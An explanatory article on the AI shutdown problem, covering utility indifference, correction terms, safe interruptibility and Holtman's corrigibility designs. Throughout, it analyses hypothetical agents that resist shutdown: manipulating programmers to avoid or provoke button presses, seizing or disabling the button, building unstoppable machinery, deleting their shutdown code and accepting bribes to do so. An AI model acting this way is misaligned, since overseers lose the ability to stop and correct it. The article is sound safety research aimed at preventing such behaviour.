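# The 2015 shutdown problem in AI alignment and the proposals that followed from it

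## Can a reward for shutting down make the agent leave the button alone?

The shutdown problem in AI alignment is the problem of designing an agent that shuts down when people tell it to, doesn't try to influence whether they tell it, and otherwise works competently. An agent with a task to finish usually has a reason to resist, because it can do no more of the task once somebody has switched it off. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether a suitable utility function, which gives every outcome a number, could remove that reason. They imagined an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements for it:

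- D1: shut down when somebody presses the button.
- D2: do not prevent the press.
- D3: do not cause the press.
- D4: build only successors that also obey shutdown.
- D5: otherwise pursue the ordinary task as well as possible.

One way to get an agent to shut down on command is to pay it for doing so. Soares and colleagues try this first. Their agent takes one action, $a_1$, then observes whether the programmers have pressed the shutdown button, then takes a second and last action, $a_2$. It maximises expected utility, so it rates each first action by the probability-weighted average of what may follow. As long as nobody presses the button, the normal utility function $U_N$, which describes the agent's ordinary task, settles what the outcome is worth. After a press the shutdown utility function $U_S$ takes over. In its simplest form it pays a fixed reward $c$ for shutting down and some lower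 amount $c_{\text{low}}$ for anything else:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ c & \text{if somebody presses it and the agent shuts down} \\ c_{\text{low}} & \text{if somebody presses it and the agent does anything else} \end{cases}$$

After a press, this agent gives more utility to shutting down than to not shutting down, whatever the two values are, so it meets D1 (shut down when somebody presses the button). The problem is its first action, which it takes before it knows whether anyone will press the button and while it can still influence whether they do. On its own, $U_S$ leads to the same choices for every size of $c$, because adding a constant to a utility function never changes which option is best. But when $U_S$ is combined with another utility function, the size of $c$ determines how shutting down compares with carrying on.

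### Rewards that are too low or too high

Take an agent with three possible first actions. By default it simply gets on with its task, which is worth 10 if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. It can also spend some effort on preventing a press, say by talking the programmers out of it. That leaves the task worth only 9 but cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. Or it can spend the same effort on provoking a press, which again leaves the task worth 9 and raises the chance to 0.9. The expected utilities are:

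- default: $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5c = 5 + 0.5c$
- prevent: $0.9 \times 9 + 0.1c = 8.1 + 0.1c$
- cause: $0.1 \times 9 + 0.9c = 0.9 + 0.9c$

Preventing beats the default when $3.1 > 0.4c$, that is, when $c$ is below 7.75. Causing beats the default when $0.4c > 4.1$, that is, when $c$ is above 10.25.

| Reward $c$ | Default | Prevent | Cause | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 | prevent |
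| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 | default |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 | cause |

The general case needs only a little algebra. Let $v$ be the value of the default action if nobody presses, $\chi$ the task value that manipulation costs, and $\delta$ the amount by which manipulation shifts the probability of a press (0.4 in the example). Subtract the expected utility of the default from that of preventing, and what remains is

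$$\delta (v - c) - \chi \cdot P(\text{no press} \mid \text{prevent}).$$

The left-hand term is the gain from moving a slice of probability out of the branch worth $c$ and into the branch worth $v$. The right-hand term is the cost, which the agent bears only if nobody presses. Lower $c$ far enough and the gain outgrows the cost, however large $\chi$ is and however small $\delta$ is, provided that $\delta$ is above zero. This is Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper: for any costly action that makes a press less likely, there is a threshold such that every $c$ below it leads the agent to prefer that action to the default. For causing a press the difference is

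$$\delta (c - v) - \chi \cdot P(\text{no press} \mid \text{cause}),$$

and now raising $c$ does the damage. This is Theorem 2.

*A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* uses a gambler to show that the problem isn't specific to buttons. Someone with an even chance of winning $100 or $10 should accept a cut in the top prize to $90 if it raises the chance of winning that prize to three in four, since the expected value rises from $55 to $70. An agent makes the same trade when it sacrifices part of its task to avoid a low-reward shutdown.

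The two theorems also cover some innocent behaviour. Soares and colleagues give the case of an agent that takes extra trouble to make a subagent corrigible (willing to accept correction), and so helps convince the programmers that they need not press the button. This agent gives up task value and lowers the chance of a press, which is enough for Theorem 1 to apply. The theorems show that a badly chosen $c$ would make the agent take bad actions as well as innocent ones like this.

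In the example, the safe range for $c$, from 7.75 to 10.25, extends further below the task's value of 10 than above it. This is because manipulation lowers the agent's utility only if the button isn't pressed, which happens nine times in ten when the agent tries to prevent a press and one time in ten when it tries to cause one. An agent that could press the button with certainty would never incur this loss, so any $c$ above 10 would give it a reason to press. An agent that can't reach the button is worse because, as Soares and colleagues note, it may deliberately do harm to frighten its programmers into pressing.

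The range also narrows as the utility penalty for manipulation falls. If preventing or causing a button press loses the agent 0.1 instead of 1, the safe values of $c$ run only from 9.775 to 10.025. As the penalty approaches zero, the range narrows to 10, which is the most that $U_N$ can yield if nobody presses the button and the value Soares and colleagues recommend for this simple case. A very capable agent could presumably manipulate people with little loss of utility, so $c$ must be set most precisely for the agents with which a mistake would matter most.

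### When the agent's prospects change

Suppose the programmers do set the reward to exactly 10, which matches the agent's prospects on one particular day. Soares and colleagues imagine that the agent then wins the lottery and can achieve far more, as measured by $U_N$, than before.

If the task in the example becomes worth 20 while $c$ stays at 10, the default is worth $0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 10 = 15$. Preventing a press, at a cost of 1, is worth $0.9 \times 19 + 0.1 \times 10 = 18.1$. The agent would give up as much as 4.4 of its 20 units to reduce the chance of a press to 0.1. The safe range for $c$ is now 17.75 to 20.25, well above the old constant of 10.

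Bad luck that lowers the task's value to 4 has the opposite effect. The default is then worth 7, but the agent wrecks the task completely, because doing so in a way that raises the chance of a button press to 0.9 is worth 9.

A casino scene in the *Guide* shows the same thing. A blue box holds $100 if a hidden coin has landed heads and nothing if it has landed tails. The attendant wants the player not to care which box she gets, so he puts $50, the blue box's expected value, into a red box. The player will get the red box if anybody presses a button within five minutes, and the blue one otherwise. Then the attendant uncovers the coin. If it shows tails, the player wants somebody to press the button, and if it shows heads, she wants nobody to. The *Guide* uses this scene to illustrate a subtler fault called managing the news, but it better illustrates the fixed reward, because the amount in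 the red box is set before the coin is uncovered and never changes afterwards.

The reward for shutting down therefore has to change with what the agent could get by continuing to run, and nobody can specify that amount in advance.

### Armstrong's correction

A method for this already existed in *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The report describes a person ready to detonate explosives and destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI can foresee this, so it will plan to seize the explosives, the detonator or the person before it defects. If it valued being blown up as much as defecting successfully, it would have no reason to seize them. But to set those two values equal by hand, its makers would need to know how much it valued defection, and if they knew that, they would make defection worthless to it instead.

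Armstrong's way round this is to make the AI indifferent to one random event, $X$, which stands between the detonator and the explosives. A quantum measurement would do. If $X = 1$ the explosives go off, and the makers arrange for this to be very likely. If $X = 0$ they don't. Now sort all possible worlds into groups that share the same history up to the moment of $X$. Within a group $E$, call the worlds where $X = 1$ $E_1$ and the others $E_0$, and let $U(E_1)$ and $U(E_0)$ be their average utilities, weighted by probability. Worlds in $E_0$ keep their original utility $u$. Every world in $E_1$ gets a new one:

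$$v = u - U(E_1) + U(E_0).$$

Subtracting the average of $E_1$ gives that half of the group an average of zero, and adding the average of $E_0$ then makes its average equal to the other half's. The AI therefore gains nothing by changing the probability of $X = 1$. The makers need to be able to compute and alter $u$, but they don't need to understand what it rewards.

The correction is made separately for each history because a single correction for all worlds, though simpler, can fail when the AI learns something new. A reply in the discussion under Armstrong's blog post *AI indifference through utility manipulation* gives a small example, in which an AI may or may not have a backup copy. Exploding without a backup is worth 0 to it, and the other three combinations are worth 2 each. If the AI has a 50% chance of having a backup, exploding averages 1 and surviving averages 2, so a single correction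 adds 1 to both explosion worlds to make the averages equal. If the AI then discovers that it has no backup, exploding is worth 1 and surviving is worth 2, so it is no longer indifferent. The same problem arises in the lottery example. A separate correction for each history prevents this, because the AI can't learn anything before $X$ that distinguishes two worlds with the same history.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, credits this report with the first proposal for solving the shutdown problem, but judges that the proposal did not succeed. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, later extended the method from explosives to a change of goals. When an agent that has been maximising $u$ receives a signal to maximise $v$ instead, its utility becomes $v$, minus what it expects from $v$ after the change,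 plus what it would have expected from $u$ had the signal failed. Soares and colleagues, including Armstrong, adapt this version for their button.

### The correction term in the 2015 model

In place of the fixed reward they allow any shutdown utility function $U_S$ and add to it a correction $f$ that depends on the first action:

$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses it} \end{cases}$$

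$$f(a_1) = E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1] - E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1].$$

Here $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ is the average task value that the agent expects if it takes $a_1$ and nobody then presses the button. Soares and colleagues call this part the bonus. It compensates the agent for what it would lose from a press, which removes its reason to prevent one. The part after the minus sign is the penalty, which subtracts whatever the agent expects to earn from $U_S$ itself and so removes its reason to cause a press.

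Suppose $U_S$ gives 1 for a shutdown and 0 for anything else, and the task is again worth 10. For the default action, $f$ is $10 - 1 = 9$, so a shutdown after a press is worth $1 + 9 = 10$, as much as the agent expects without a press. For preventing or causing a press, $f$ is 8, and the agent expects 9 whether or not the button is pressed. The agent therefore chooses the default, and the press probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 no longer affect the result. If the task becomes worth 20, $f$ for the default rises automatically to 19.

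Without the bonus, a press would be worth 0 on average, compared with 10 for carrying on, and the agent would go back to preventing presses. If only the penalty were left out, a press would be worth one unit too much, so the agent would give up as much as 0.4 units of task value to raise the chance of a press from 0.5 to 0.9. The penalty also makes the scale of $U_S$ harmless, because adding a thousand to every value of $U_S$ lowers $f$ by a thousand.

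We can compute $f$ even though its definition looks circular, with $f$ depending on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on $U$, which contains $f$. By the time the agent chooses its second action, the first is in the past, so $f(a_1)$ is a constant, and adding a constant to every option doesn't change their ranking. The choice after a press therefore depends only on $U_S$, and the choice without a press depends only on $U_N$. We can work out these two choices first, then $f$, and then the best first action.

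The bonus's effect depends heavily on which expected reward it matches. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) examines a naive version in which the agent's reward for shutting down equals what it would expect to receive from the button state onward. That may be much less than the agent could have received by avoiding the state altogether, so it can still have a reason to avoid the button. The paper suggests giving the agent the reward it would expect if it avoided shutdown, which is closer to the bonus in $f$.

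Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that for an agent that acts over more steps, $f$ would need a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, work out the many-step case for an agent that switches from one reward to another and receives the correction at the moment of the switch. Their running example is a robot that first works at the door of a concert, handing out wristbands to guests who look old enough to drink. It loses a point whenever a human spot check, which covers one guest in a hundred, finds a mistake. Later it works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to somebody with a wristband. A robot that maximises the sum of the two rewards gives everybody a wristband, because this earns an expected 0.99 points per guest, against about 0.50 for doing the door job honestly.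 When the robot moves to the bar, the correction gives it the most it could still expect from the door reward, minus what it now expects to earn from drinks. The expected reward from drinks therefore cancels out while the robot is at the door, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. At the bar, it still serves anyone wearing one.

### How the corrected agent behaves

Theorem 3 follows from the argument about circularity. After a press, the agent chooses its second action exactly as a maximiser of $U_S$ would, so it shuts down if $U_S$ rewards shutting down.

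By Theorem 4, the agent prefers whichever first action has the higher expected task value given no press, regardless of how the actions affect the probability of a press. The proof takes three steps.

1. Without a press, the expected utility of $a_1$ is $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$, by the definition of $U$.
2. With a press it is $E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a_1] + f(a_1)$. Write out $f$, and the two $U_S$ terms cancel and leave $E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a_1]$ again.
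3. Both branches have the same value, so any mixture of them has that value too. The probability of a press drops out.

The agent will therefore not give up any task value to make a button press more or less likely. With a fixed reward, this is true only if $c$ is chosen perfectly, and only until the agent's prospects change.

An average over the cases without a press is defined only if such cases are possible. Armstrong warned about this in 2010. If an AI works out beforehand that $X = 0$ cannot happen, it has to divide zero by zero to calculate its correction. This is one of his reasons for recommending a quantum measurement, whose probability the AI can't reason down to zero. In the 2015 model, $f$ would also be undefined if the first action made a press certain.

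By Theorem 5, before the observation the agent acts exactly like a maximiser of $U_N$ that is certain nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it continues to maximise $U_N$.

The *Guide* explains this with two boxes again. A player divides $100 between a red box and a blue one, and a coin toss decides which box she gets. The attendant promises to adjust the blue box to match the red one before the toss. She should put the whole $100 into the red box, since the blue box will then hold $100 too. She would do the same if she knew the coin would give her the red box.

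This comes close to a scheme that Armstrong wanted to avoid, in which an AI is made to believe that nobody will ever push its off button. Others had suggested it, but Armstrong objected that the belief is hard to define in basic terms and that planting falsehoods in a potential superintelligence could have dangerous and unpredictable effects. A commenter on his post pointed out that setting the AI's prior probability of $X = 1$ to zero would produce the same behaviour as his method. Armstrong agreed, but still preferred to alter the utilities. An AI with the altered prior might later see the "impossible" event happen, or work out that humans had tampered with its beliefs and why. An AI with altered utilities knows that the button may be pressed, but its utility doesn't depend on whether that happens.

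Armstrong and O'Rourke prove a general form of the equivalence. An agent that gets the same constant reward whenever a coin lands heads will bet on tails at any odds, because its bets don't affect its reward if the coin lands heads. It behaves as if heads were impossible. Their proof assumes that nothing the agent does can change the probability of the event. The coin meets this assumption, and Armstrong intended his quantum measurement to meet it too. But Soares and colleagues base their correction on the button press itself, which the agent can make more or less likely. Their agent rates each first action by the worlds in which that action leads to no press, and the action can influence which worlds those are.

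At this point the construction seems to meet four of the five requirements. D1 follows from Theorem 3. D5 (otherwise maximise $U_N$) follows from Theorem 5, if we accept that an agent that makes no allowance for being switched off is working normally.

Indifference does not guarantee D2 and D3 (neither prevent the press nor cause it). Soares and colleagues show that the agent can gain by managing the news, that is, by arranging for a press to follow bad outcomes. Even without such a gain, the agent has no reason to avoid interfering with the button when doing so has no downside, and Armstrong concedes that an indifferent AI might dismantle the button if it needed the raw materials. Indifference to one switch also does not extend to other means of control. The same commenter argued that an AI with no concern about the explosives would still worry about somebody cutting the power, and so would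 appear cooperative until it was strong enough to survive any countermeasure. Armstrong replied that the AI might deal with the other countermeasures first, which could give people some time.

This approach fails D4, which requires the agent to build only successors that also obey shutdown. An agent that plans as if nobody will press the button has no reason to use resources to make the machines it builds respond to a shutdown button.

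## Why does utility indifference fail, and has anyone repaired it?

Soares and colleagues use a building site to show that D4 fails. An agent is about to start a construction project and will write the software that controls the heavy machinery. It could program the machines to halt safely when somebody presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra computing time, which lowers $U_N$ by 0.01, and suppose $U_S$ falls by a million if the machinery keeps running after a press.

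| Software | $U_N$ if nobody presses | $U_S$ after a press | Correction $f$ | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stoppable | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Unstoppable | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the unstoppable software for a gain of 0.01, and would do so even if a press were 99% likely. Theorem 6 of the 2015 paper generalizes this result. The agent prefers one action to another if the first is better by $\varepsilon > 0$ according to $U_N$ given no press, even if it is worse by $\delta > 0$ according to $U_S$ given a press. This holds however small $\varepsilon$ is and however large $\delta$ is.

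The cause is the penalty half of the correction term, which subtracts the agent's expected value of $U_S$. When the agent expects a loss of a million, subtracting that loss adds a million to its total. The correction therefore fully compensates the agent for any damage it does to its own shutdown. D1 still holds in a narrow sense, since the agent would stop the machines after the button is pressed if it could, but by then it has built machines that nobody can stop. The simpler compensation in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* also fails to make AI systems preserve shutdown in their subagents.

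An agent that can rewrite itself has the same choice to make about its own code. Arbital's *Utility indifference* credits Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of the 2015 paper's authors, with this objection, which they direct at a version of the correction that LessWrong preserves in the article's revision history. In the notation used here, the agent receives after a press

$$\theta = \max_a E[U_N \mid a] - \max_a E[U_S \mid a]$$

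on top of $U_S$. The value of $\theta$ changes as the agent's prospects change. If the agent judges the future by today's $\theta$, it will disapprove of its own later versions, which will use a different one. If its utility function already allows for the later values, then anything that ruins its prospects under $U_S$ raises $\theta$ by the same amount. Deleting the shutdown function is a disaster in the worlds where somebody presses the button, but the higher $\theta$ cancels the disaster out. The agent then behaves as if $U_N$ were its whole utility function, and has no reason to keep the code that shuts it down. The article's rule of thumb is "never put a negative sign in front of a utility function".

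### The price of staying stoppable

Soares and colleagues trace Theorem 6 to their own requirements. D5 requires the agent to maximise $U_N$ as long as nobody has pressed the button, and a strict maximiser of $U_N$ would take the extra 0.01. D4 requires stoppable machines, which sometimes means accepting a lower $U_N$. An agent can't satisfy both requirements when stoppability lowers $U_N$ even slightly.

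Soares and colleagues reject the obvious remedy of giving D4 priority, because an agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might use valuable resources to verify, over and over, that it could still shut down if asked. The agent therefore needs a limit on how much $U_N$ it will give up to remain stoppable. None of the five requirements sets that limit, and Soares and colleagues leave it as an open question. They add that Armstrong's own version of indifference avoids the failure on the building site, but that an agent built that way still acts as if it had false beliefs and so accepts bad gambles.

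### The coin and the arm

The correction term also fails in a way unrelated to successors. Under Theorem 4, the agent won't sacrifice utility to change the probability of a press, but it may do so to change which events a press is correlated with.

Soares and colleagues use a coin toss. $U_N$ is 10 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. The agent can simply watch, which is worth 5. Or it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only when the coin has landed heads, so

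$$E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, \text{arm}] = 1 \times 10 + 0 \times 0 = 10.$$

After tails, the arm presses the button, and the correction raises the agent's expected utility to 10 in that case too. The agent therefore builds the arm. It would do so even if building the arm reduced $U_N$ by 4, because it would still expect 6 with the arm and only 5 without it.

The coin is still as likely to land tails, but the arm moves the bad result into the cases that the agent's calculation leaves out. The same trick makes any gamble attractive. If the agent could arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it lost, it would choose a one-in-a-million chance of a utility of 10 over a certain utility of 9.

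This violates D3, and the reverse of the example violates D2. If somebody has already built an arm that presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only after tails, so the agent has a reason to remove the arm. The arm is harmless, but people can play the same role. Soares and colleagues consider programmers who would shut the agent down if they saw it receive what it regards as very good news, which would give the agent an incentive to alter the programmers. An agent that can't reach its own button might also commit to doing something destructive after every disappointing result, so that somebody else presses the button.

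"Corrigibility", the 2015 paper, compares this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the world probably is, given that the agent has taken it. Causal decision theory counts only what the action brings about. The philosopher David Lewis criticised the evidential theory in 1981 for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news", and the paper borrows the phrase "managing the news" from him. The comparison isn't exact, because an evidential agent treats its own action as news, whereas the corrected agent treats the button not being pressed as news and acts to make that news good.

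Removing the correction term doesn't cure the fault. The Arbital article considers an agent that gives $U_N$ a fixed weight of 0.75 and $U_S$ a fixed weight of 0.25, whatever the real probability of a press:

$$0.75 \, E[U_N \mid \text{no press};\, a] + 0.25 \, E[U_S \mid \text{press};\, a].$$

This sum has no minus sign, and on the building site the agent would choose well, because unstoppable software would gain it 0.0075 and lose it 250,000. But if an asteroid had a 99% chance of hitting the Earth, the agent would seize the button and commit itself to pressing it if and only if the asteroid struck. The asteroid would then miss in every world where the button isn't pressed, which improves the first half of the sum. The article calls a button used this way an "outcome pump".

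### Compensation for what would have happened

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem of managing the news. The agent would consider what would have happened if nobody had pressed the button, whereas the 2015 correction uses what is likely given that nobody did. They left the details to later work, but their own coin example is enough to test the idea, and the result depends on how much of the actual situation the counterfactual keeps.

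Suppose the compensation after a press is the task value the agent would have got if something had blocked the press, averaged over both results of the toss. That average is 5, with or without the arm. With the arm, the agent gets 10 from the task after heads and 5 in compensation after tails, for an expected value of $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 5 = 7.5$. Watching is worth only 5, so the agent still builds the arm.

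Now match the compensation to the actual result. After tails, an agent whose button nobody had pressed would have got 0, so the compensation is 0 and the arm is worth $0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 0 = 5$. The agent gains nothing from building it, and the slightest cost is enough to put it off. The same holds for an arm that presses on heads:

| Compensation after a press | Watch | Arm presses on tails | Arm presses on heads |
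|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 correction | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Averaged over both results | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| Matched to the actual result | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The 2015 correction can't do this matching, because $f$ depends only on the agent's first action and the coin lands afterwards. Armstrong's 2010 scheme comes closer because it uses a separate correction for each history, provided the coin lands before the event that decides between the two utility functions.

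Matching needs a causal model in which it makes sense to change the button press and leave everything before it alone. This is easy for an arm and a coin. When programmers press the button because of something they have seen, the agent must imagine them seeing the same thing and not pressing it. The Arbital article describes a rule of this kind proposed by Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor. Their agent evaluates each branch as if an outside intervention had set the button, so it gains nothing by correlating the press with an asteroid strike. The article tentatively suggests that such an agent might assign very low or zero probability to the world it is in, because it can no longer account for the real connection between the button and everything else.

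Even where matching works, it only stops the agent from managing the news. In the building site example, the penalty would still cancel out the million, and the agent would still write the unstoppable software.

### Interruptions that an agent does not learn from

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Orseau and Armstrong turned from agents that plan with a given utility function to agents that learn from rewards. Their aim, as Yudkowsky sums it up in *Interruptibility* on GreaterWrong, is that an interrupted agent must not learn to avoid future interruptions.

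"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets more reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. It rains half the time, and then a human has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. These interruptions reduce the reward the robot gets from working outdoors, so it may learn to stay inside. The paper's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour, imposed by an override. A policy counts as safely interruptible if, in the long run, its choices come arbitrarily close to those that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again.

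Whether a learning method has this property depends on how it updates its value estimates. Q-learning keeps a table of how valuable each action is in each state, and it updates an entry using the best action available in the next state, whatever the agent does there. An interruption in the next state therefore doesn't lower the value of getting there. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the action the agent actually takes, so it learns that some states lead to interruptions.

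Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a two-state example. An agent can stay in a safe state for a reward of 0.9 per step, or keep moving between that state and another for 1 per step. If each step of delay halves a reward's value, the two options are worth 1.8 and 2. If an override forces a worthless action in the other state at least half the time, moving is worth no more than 1.75, so an agent that includes interruptions when it values its options stays in the safe state. A small change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. The modified version updates its table with an action drawn from its ordinary policy instead of the one the override imposed. Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker, averaged form of the property for an ideal agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no real computer could run it.

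The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa assume a finite world in which the agent can reach any state from any other and tries every action infinitely often. Interruptions must be random at first and may become certain only gradually, so that they don't prevent this exploration. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have chosen the right reward for the task, and they don't know whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be made safe as easily.

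Of the 2015 requirements, the override enforces D1, and the learning rule removes one source of the incentives that D2 and D3 forbid. D5 holds in the long run, and D4 doesn't come up because these agents can't modify themselves. The Arbital article argues that the result depends on the agent's inability to foresee interruptions. A Q-learner assumes that it will always take the best action, so it doesn't expect an interruption even after many of them. A more general agent that understood what an off switch does could foresee one. The article also notes that journalists reported "Safely Interruptible Agents" as a general solution to the off-switch problem, which the paper had not claimed to be. "Safely Interruptible Agents" lists scheduled interruptions as an open problem. An agent that expects to be off every night at two o'clock should prepare its work for that, but learning as if nobody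 will ever interrupt it gives it no reason to.

### Rewards that depend on events out of the agent's reach

The 2015 correction fails in the coin example because the agent can influence the event that its reward depends on. Armstrong and O'Rourke call an event riggable if the agent's choice of policy can change its probability, and unriggable otherwise. Besides the corrective reward for switching goals, they offer two ways to replace a riggable event with an unriggable one.

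Under the policy counterfactual, the agent's reward depends on whether an event would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy from the start, rather than on whether it did happen. In one example, a robot at a concert sells drinks to guests with wristbands, and the default policy is to check everybody's ID. Under that policy, only guests old enough to drink would have wristbands, so the robot no longer gains extra reward by handing out more of them. It then gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes are old enough. The robot doesn't have to actually check everybody's ID, which would annoy the guests.

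Applied to a shutdown button, this method would produce an agent that shuts down if the programmers *would have* pressed the button had the agent behaved differently. When the programmers do press it, the agent may have no reason to obey, which violates D1. Armstrong and O'Rourke concede that the method is no use if people need control in the actual world.

Their causal counterfactual is meant to give people that control. It ties the agent's two rewards to a pair of protected events that the agent can't influence or tell apart from the event the designers care about. In the concert hall, these are the random spot checks. The robot's drinks reward counts only for guests whom a human has checked, and because the robot usually can't tell which guests those are, it treats every guest as if they might have been checked. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that once the real event is certain regardless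 of what the agent does, the agent maximises the reward that corresponds to that event. This would secure D1 after a press that the agent can no longer undo. The method requires designers to find protected events that stay possible after every history and are statistically independent of the rewards, which is much easier for spot checks at a bar than for a button that programmers press on their own judgement.

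The corrective reward's proposers admit that an agent would neither gain nor lose expected reward by deleting the correction, so it would have no incentive to keep it. They suggest subtracting slightly less than the full expected value of the new reward, so that the agent would gain a little from the switch. This would probably make the correction more stable, but the agent would no longer be exactly indifferent. They present indifference as a step towards corrigibility, in which an agent would actively help people to correct it.

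### Holtman's car factory

Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2020, first released in 2019) proposes the most ambitious repair. Holtman claims to meet all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth he adds, that the agent must look after the equipment it will need to shut down successfully.

He tests his designs on a simulated agent with perfect foresight that runs a car factory. The agent gets 2 points for each petrol car it builds and 1 for each electric car. After six time steps, the public decides against petrol cars and presses a button, after which the agent loses 2 points for each new petrol car. The agent can also build nine cars in a step instead of ten and use the spare capacity to lobby for an earlier or later press. Without a correction, it lobbies for delay whenever lobbying has any effect, and when its lobbying power is high, it delays the press for the factory's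 entire 25-step life.

Holtman's correction is a single payment when somebody presses the button:

$$f_c(x) = V_N(x) - V_S(x).$$

Here $x$ is the state of the world at that moment, and $V_N(x)$ and $V_S(x)$ are what an agent could earn from there by pursuing the normal reward and the shutdown reward, respectively. With this correction, the simulated agent never lobbies. It builds petrol cars until the button is pressed and electric cars afterwards.

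The calculation starts from the state at the time of the press, so a coin that has already landed tails stays tails. This is the matched compensation from the coin example. Holtman also simulated two versions of the 2015 correction, whose calculations start from the step before the press. He gave those agents a choice between 10 cars for certain and a gamble that produces either 20 cars or none, with an arm that presses the button after a loss. They took the gamble even with a 30% chance of winning.

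Holtman attributes part of the 2015 result on D4 to the model. Soares and colleagues place the utility function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so their agent has no need to protect it. Holtman stores the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent can change it. Suppose an agent with the original shutdown reward could earn 5 after a button press. The correction subtracts 5, leaving 0. If the agent has rewritten its shutdown reward before the press, it may earn only 1 as measured by the original reward, but the correction still subtracts the 5 that an unaltered agent would have earned. The agent ends up 4 worse off, so it leaves its shutdown reward alone. This answers Yudkowsky and Fallenstein's objection as it applies to the agent's own goals, provided there is some chance of a press.

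The answer doesn't extend to the rest of the world. If the agent lets its equipment for making electric cars break down, even an unaltered agent would earn less after a button press, so $V_S(x)$ falls and the correction makes up the loss, as it did on the building site. Holtman's simulations confirm this. The simulated agent won't give up one car to preserve its ability to make electric cars, and it is indifferent to whether a second assembly line has a stop function.

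Holtman therefore adds a penalty of 10,000 to the normal reward in any state from which a shutdown agent could earn less than a set minimum. With the penalty, the agent protects its equipment and builds the stoppable line. This in effect makes violating D4 subject to a fixed penalty, and the agent satisfies D5 only if "maximise $U_N$" means maximising $U_N$ with that penalty included. The penalty also covers only what the shutdown reward measures. In Holtman's example this reward counts finished cars, so the agent has no reason to make an engine-only line stoppable. For such cases he relies on advanced agents wanting to keep control of their subagents anyway, so that they can give them new tasks. They may want this, but an agent with no objection to engines being made after the shutdown button is pressed would have no reason to use its control to stop the subagents making them.

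D2 and D3 depend on engineering. The agent leaves the button alone if pressing or disabling it reduces production by 1%, but interferes if doing so raises production by 1%. Holtman suggests making interference take a lot of resources, for instance by using a button that counts as pressed as soon as a remote centre stops sending cryptographically signed messages. To disable it, the agent would have to break the encryption or steal the key.

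Holtman's proofs of D1 and D5 also rest on assumptions about the world, mainly that the agent's best action always leaves its reward function intact. Holtman breaks this assumption with the Bribal Cat, which offers the agent free petrol cars for deleting its correction. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then starts to lobby. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raises the bribe needed to about 5,000 cars, but Holtman warns that too large a penalty would make the agent devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from giant meteorites, and would leave it open to blackmail.

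Another assumption is that nothing in the world can detect which reward function the agent is running. If this assumption fails, the agent builds a device that sabotages electric-car production whenever it detects an agent with the pure shutdown reward. Such an agent exists only in the calculation of $V_S(x)$, so the device never harms real production, but it lowers the amount that the correction subtracts. The agent would then gain reward from an early press, so it lobbies for one. This is another problem caused by the minus sign that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein distrusted. Holtman removes the incentive by revising the correction so that the imagined agent has the same reward function stored in the world as the real agent, and no device can tell them apart.

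Indifference also has a drawback that no version of the correction removes. Holtman's agent can predict exactly when its shutdown button will be pressed, yet it spends the last step before shutdown upgrading a petrol line that it will never use. Holtman also reports later finding a case in which an agent meets all six requirements and may still lobby for other reasons.

### What a safe shutdown would be

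All of these designs assume that somebody has already written a good $U_S$, which Soares and colleagues call unrealistic. A program on a single computer that has had little contact with the outside world can save itself to disk and turn off the power. Shutting down is harder for an agent halfway through putting up a building. It may endanger people nearby if it stops controlling its machinery at once, but if it takes the building down first, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days after the order to stop. An agent told to dispose of dangerous materials could also find a solution that fits the wording but defeats the purpose.

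Holtman avoids this problem by not trying to specify a complete shutdown in advance. His preferred $U_S$ would make the agent quickly accept authorised changes to $U_N$, so people could write the stopping instructions to suit the situation. They would still have to write them well, but by then they would know what the agent had been building.

In 2015 Soares and colleagues expected managing the news to be easier to fix than the failure to preserve shutdown behaviour, because the compensation that causes this failure is central to indifference. Later work supports this expectation, since matched compensation deals with the coin, but D4 still needs a separate penalty, and someone has to choose its size. Soares and colleagues concluded that the shutdown problem was then unsolved, and that possibly no simple combination of $U_N$ and $U_S$ with a correction term could meet all five requirements.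 They also allowed that a solution might have to abandon utility maximisation, though they could not say what should replace it.

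## Does uncertainty about what humans want give a machine reason to keep its off switch?

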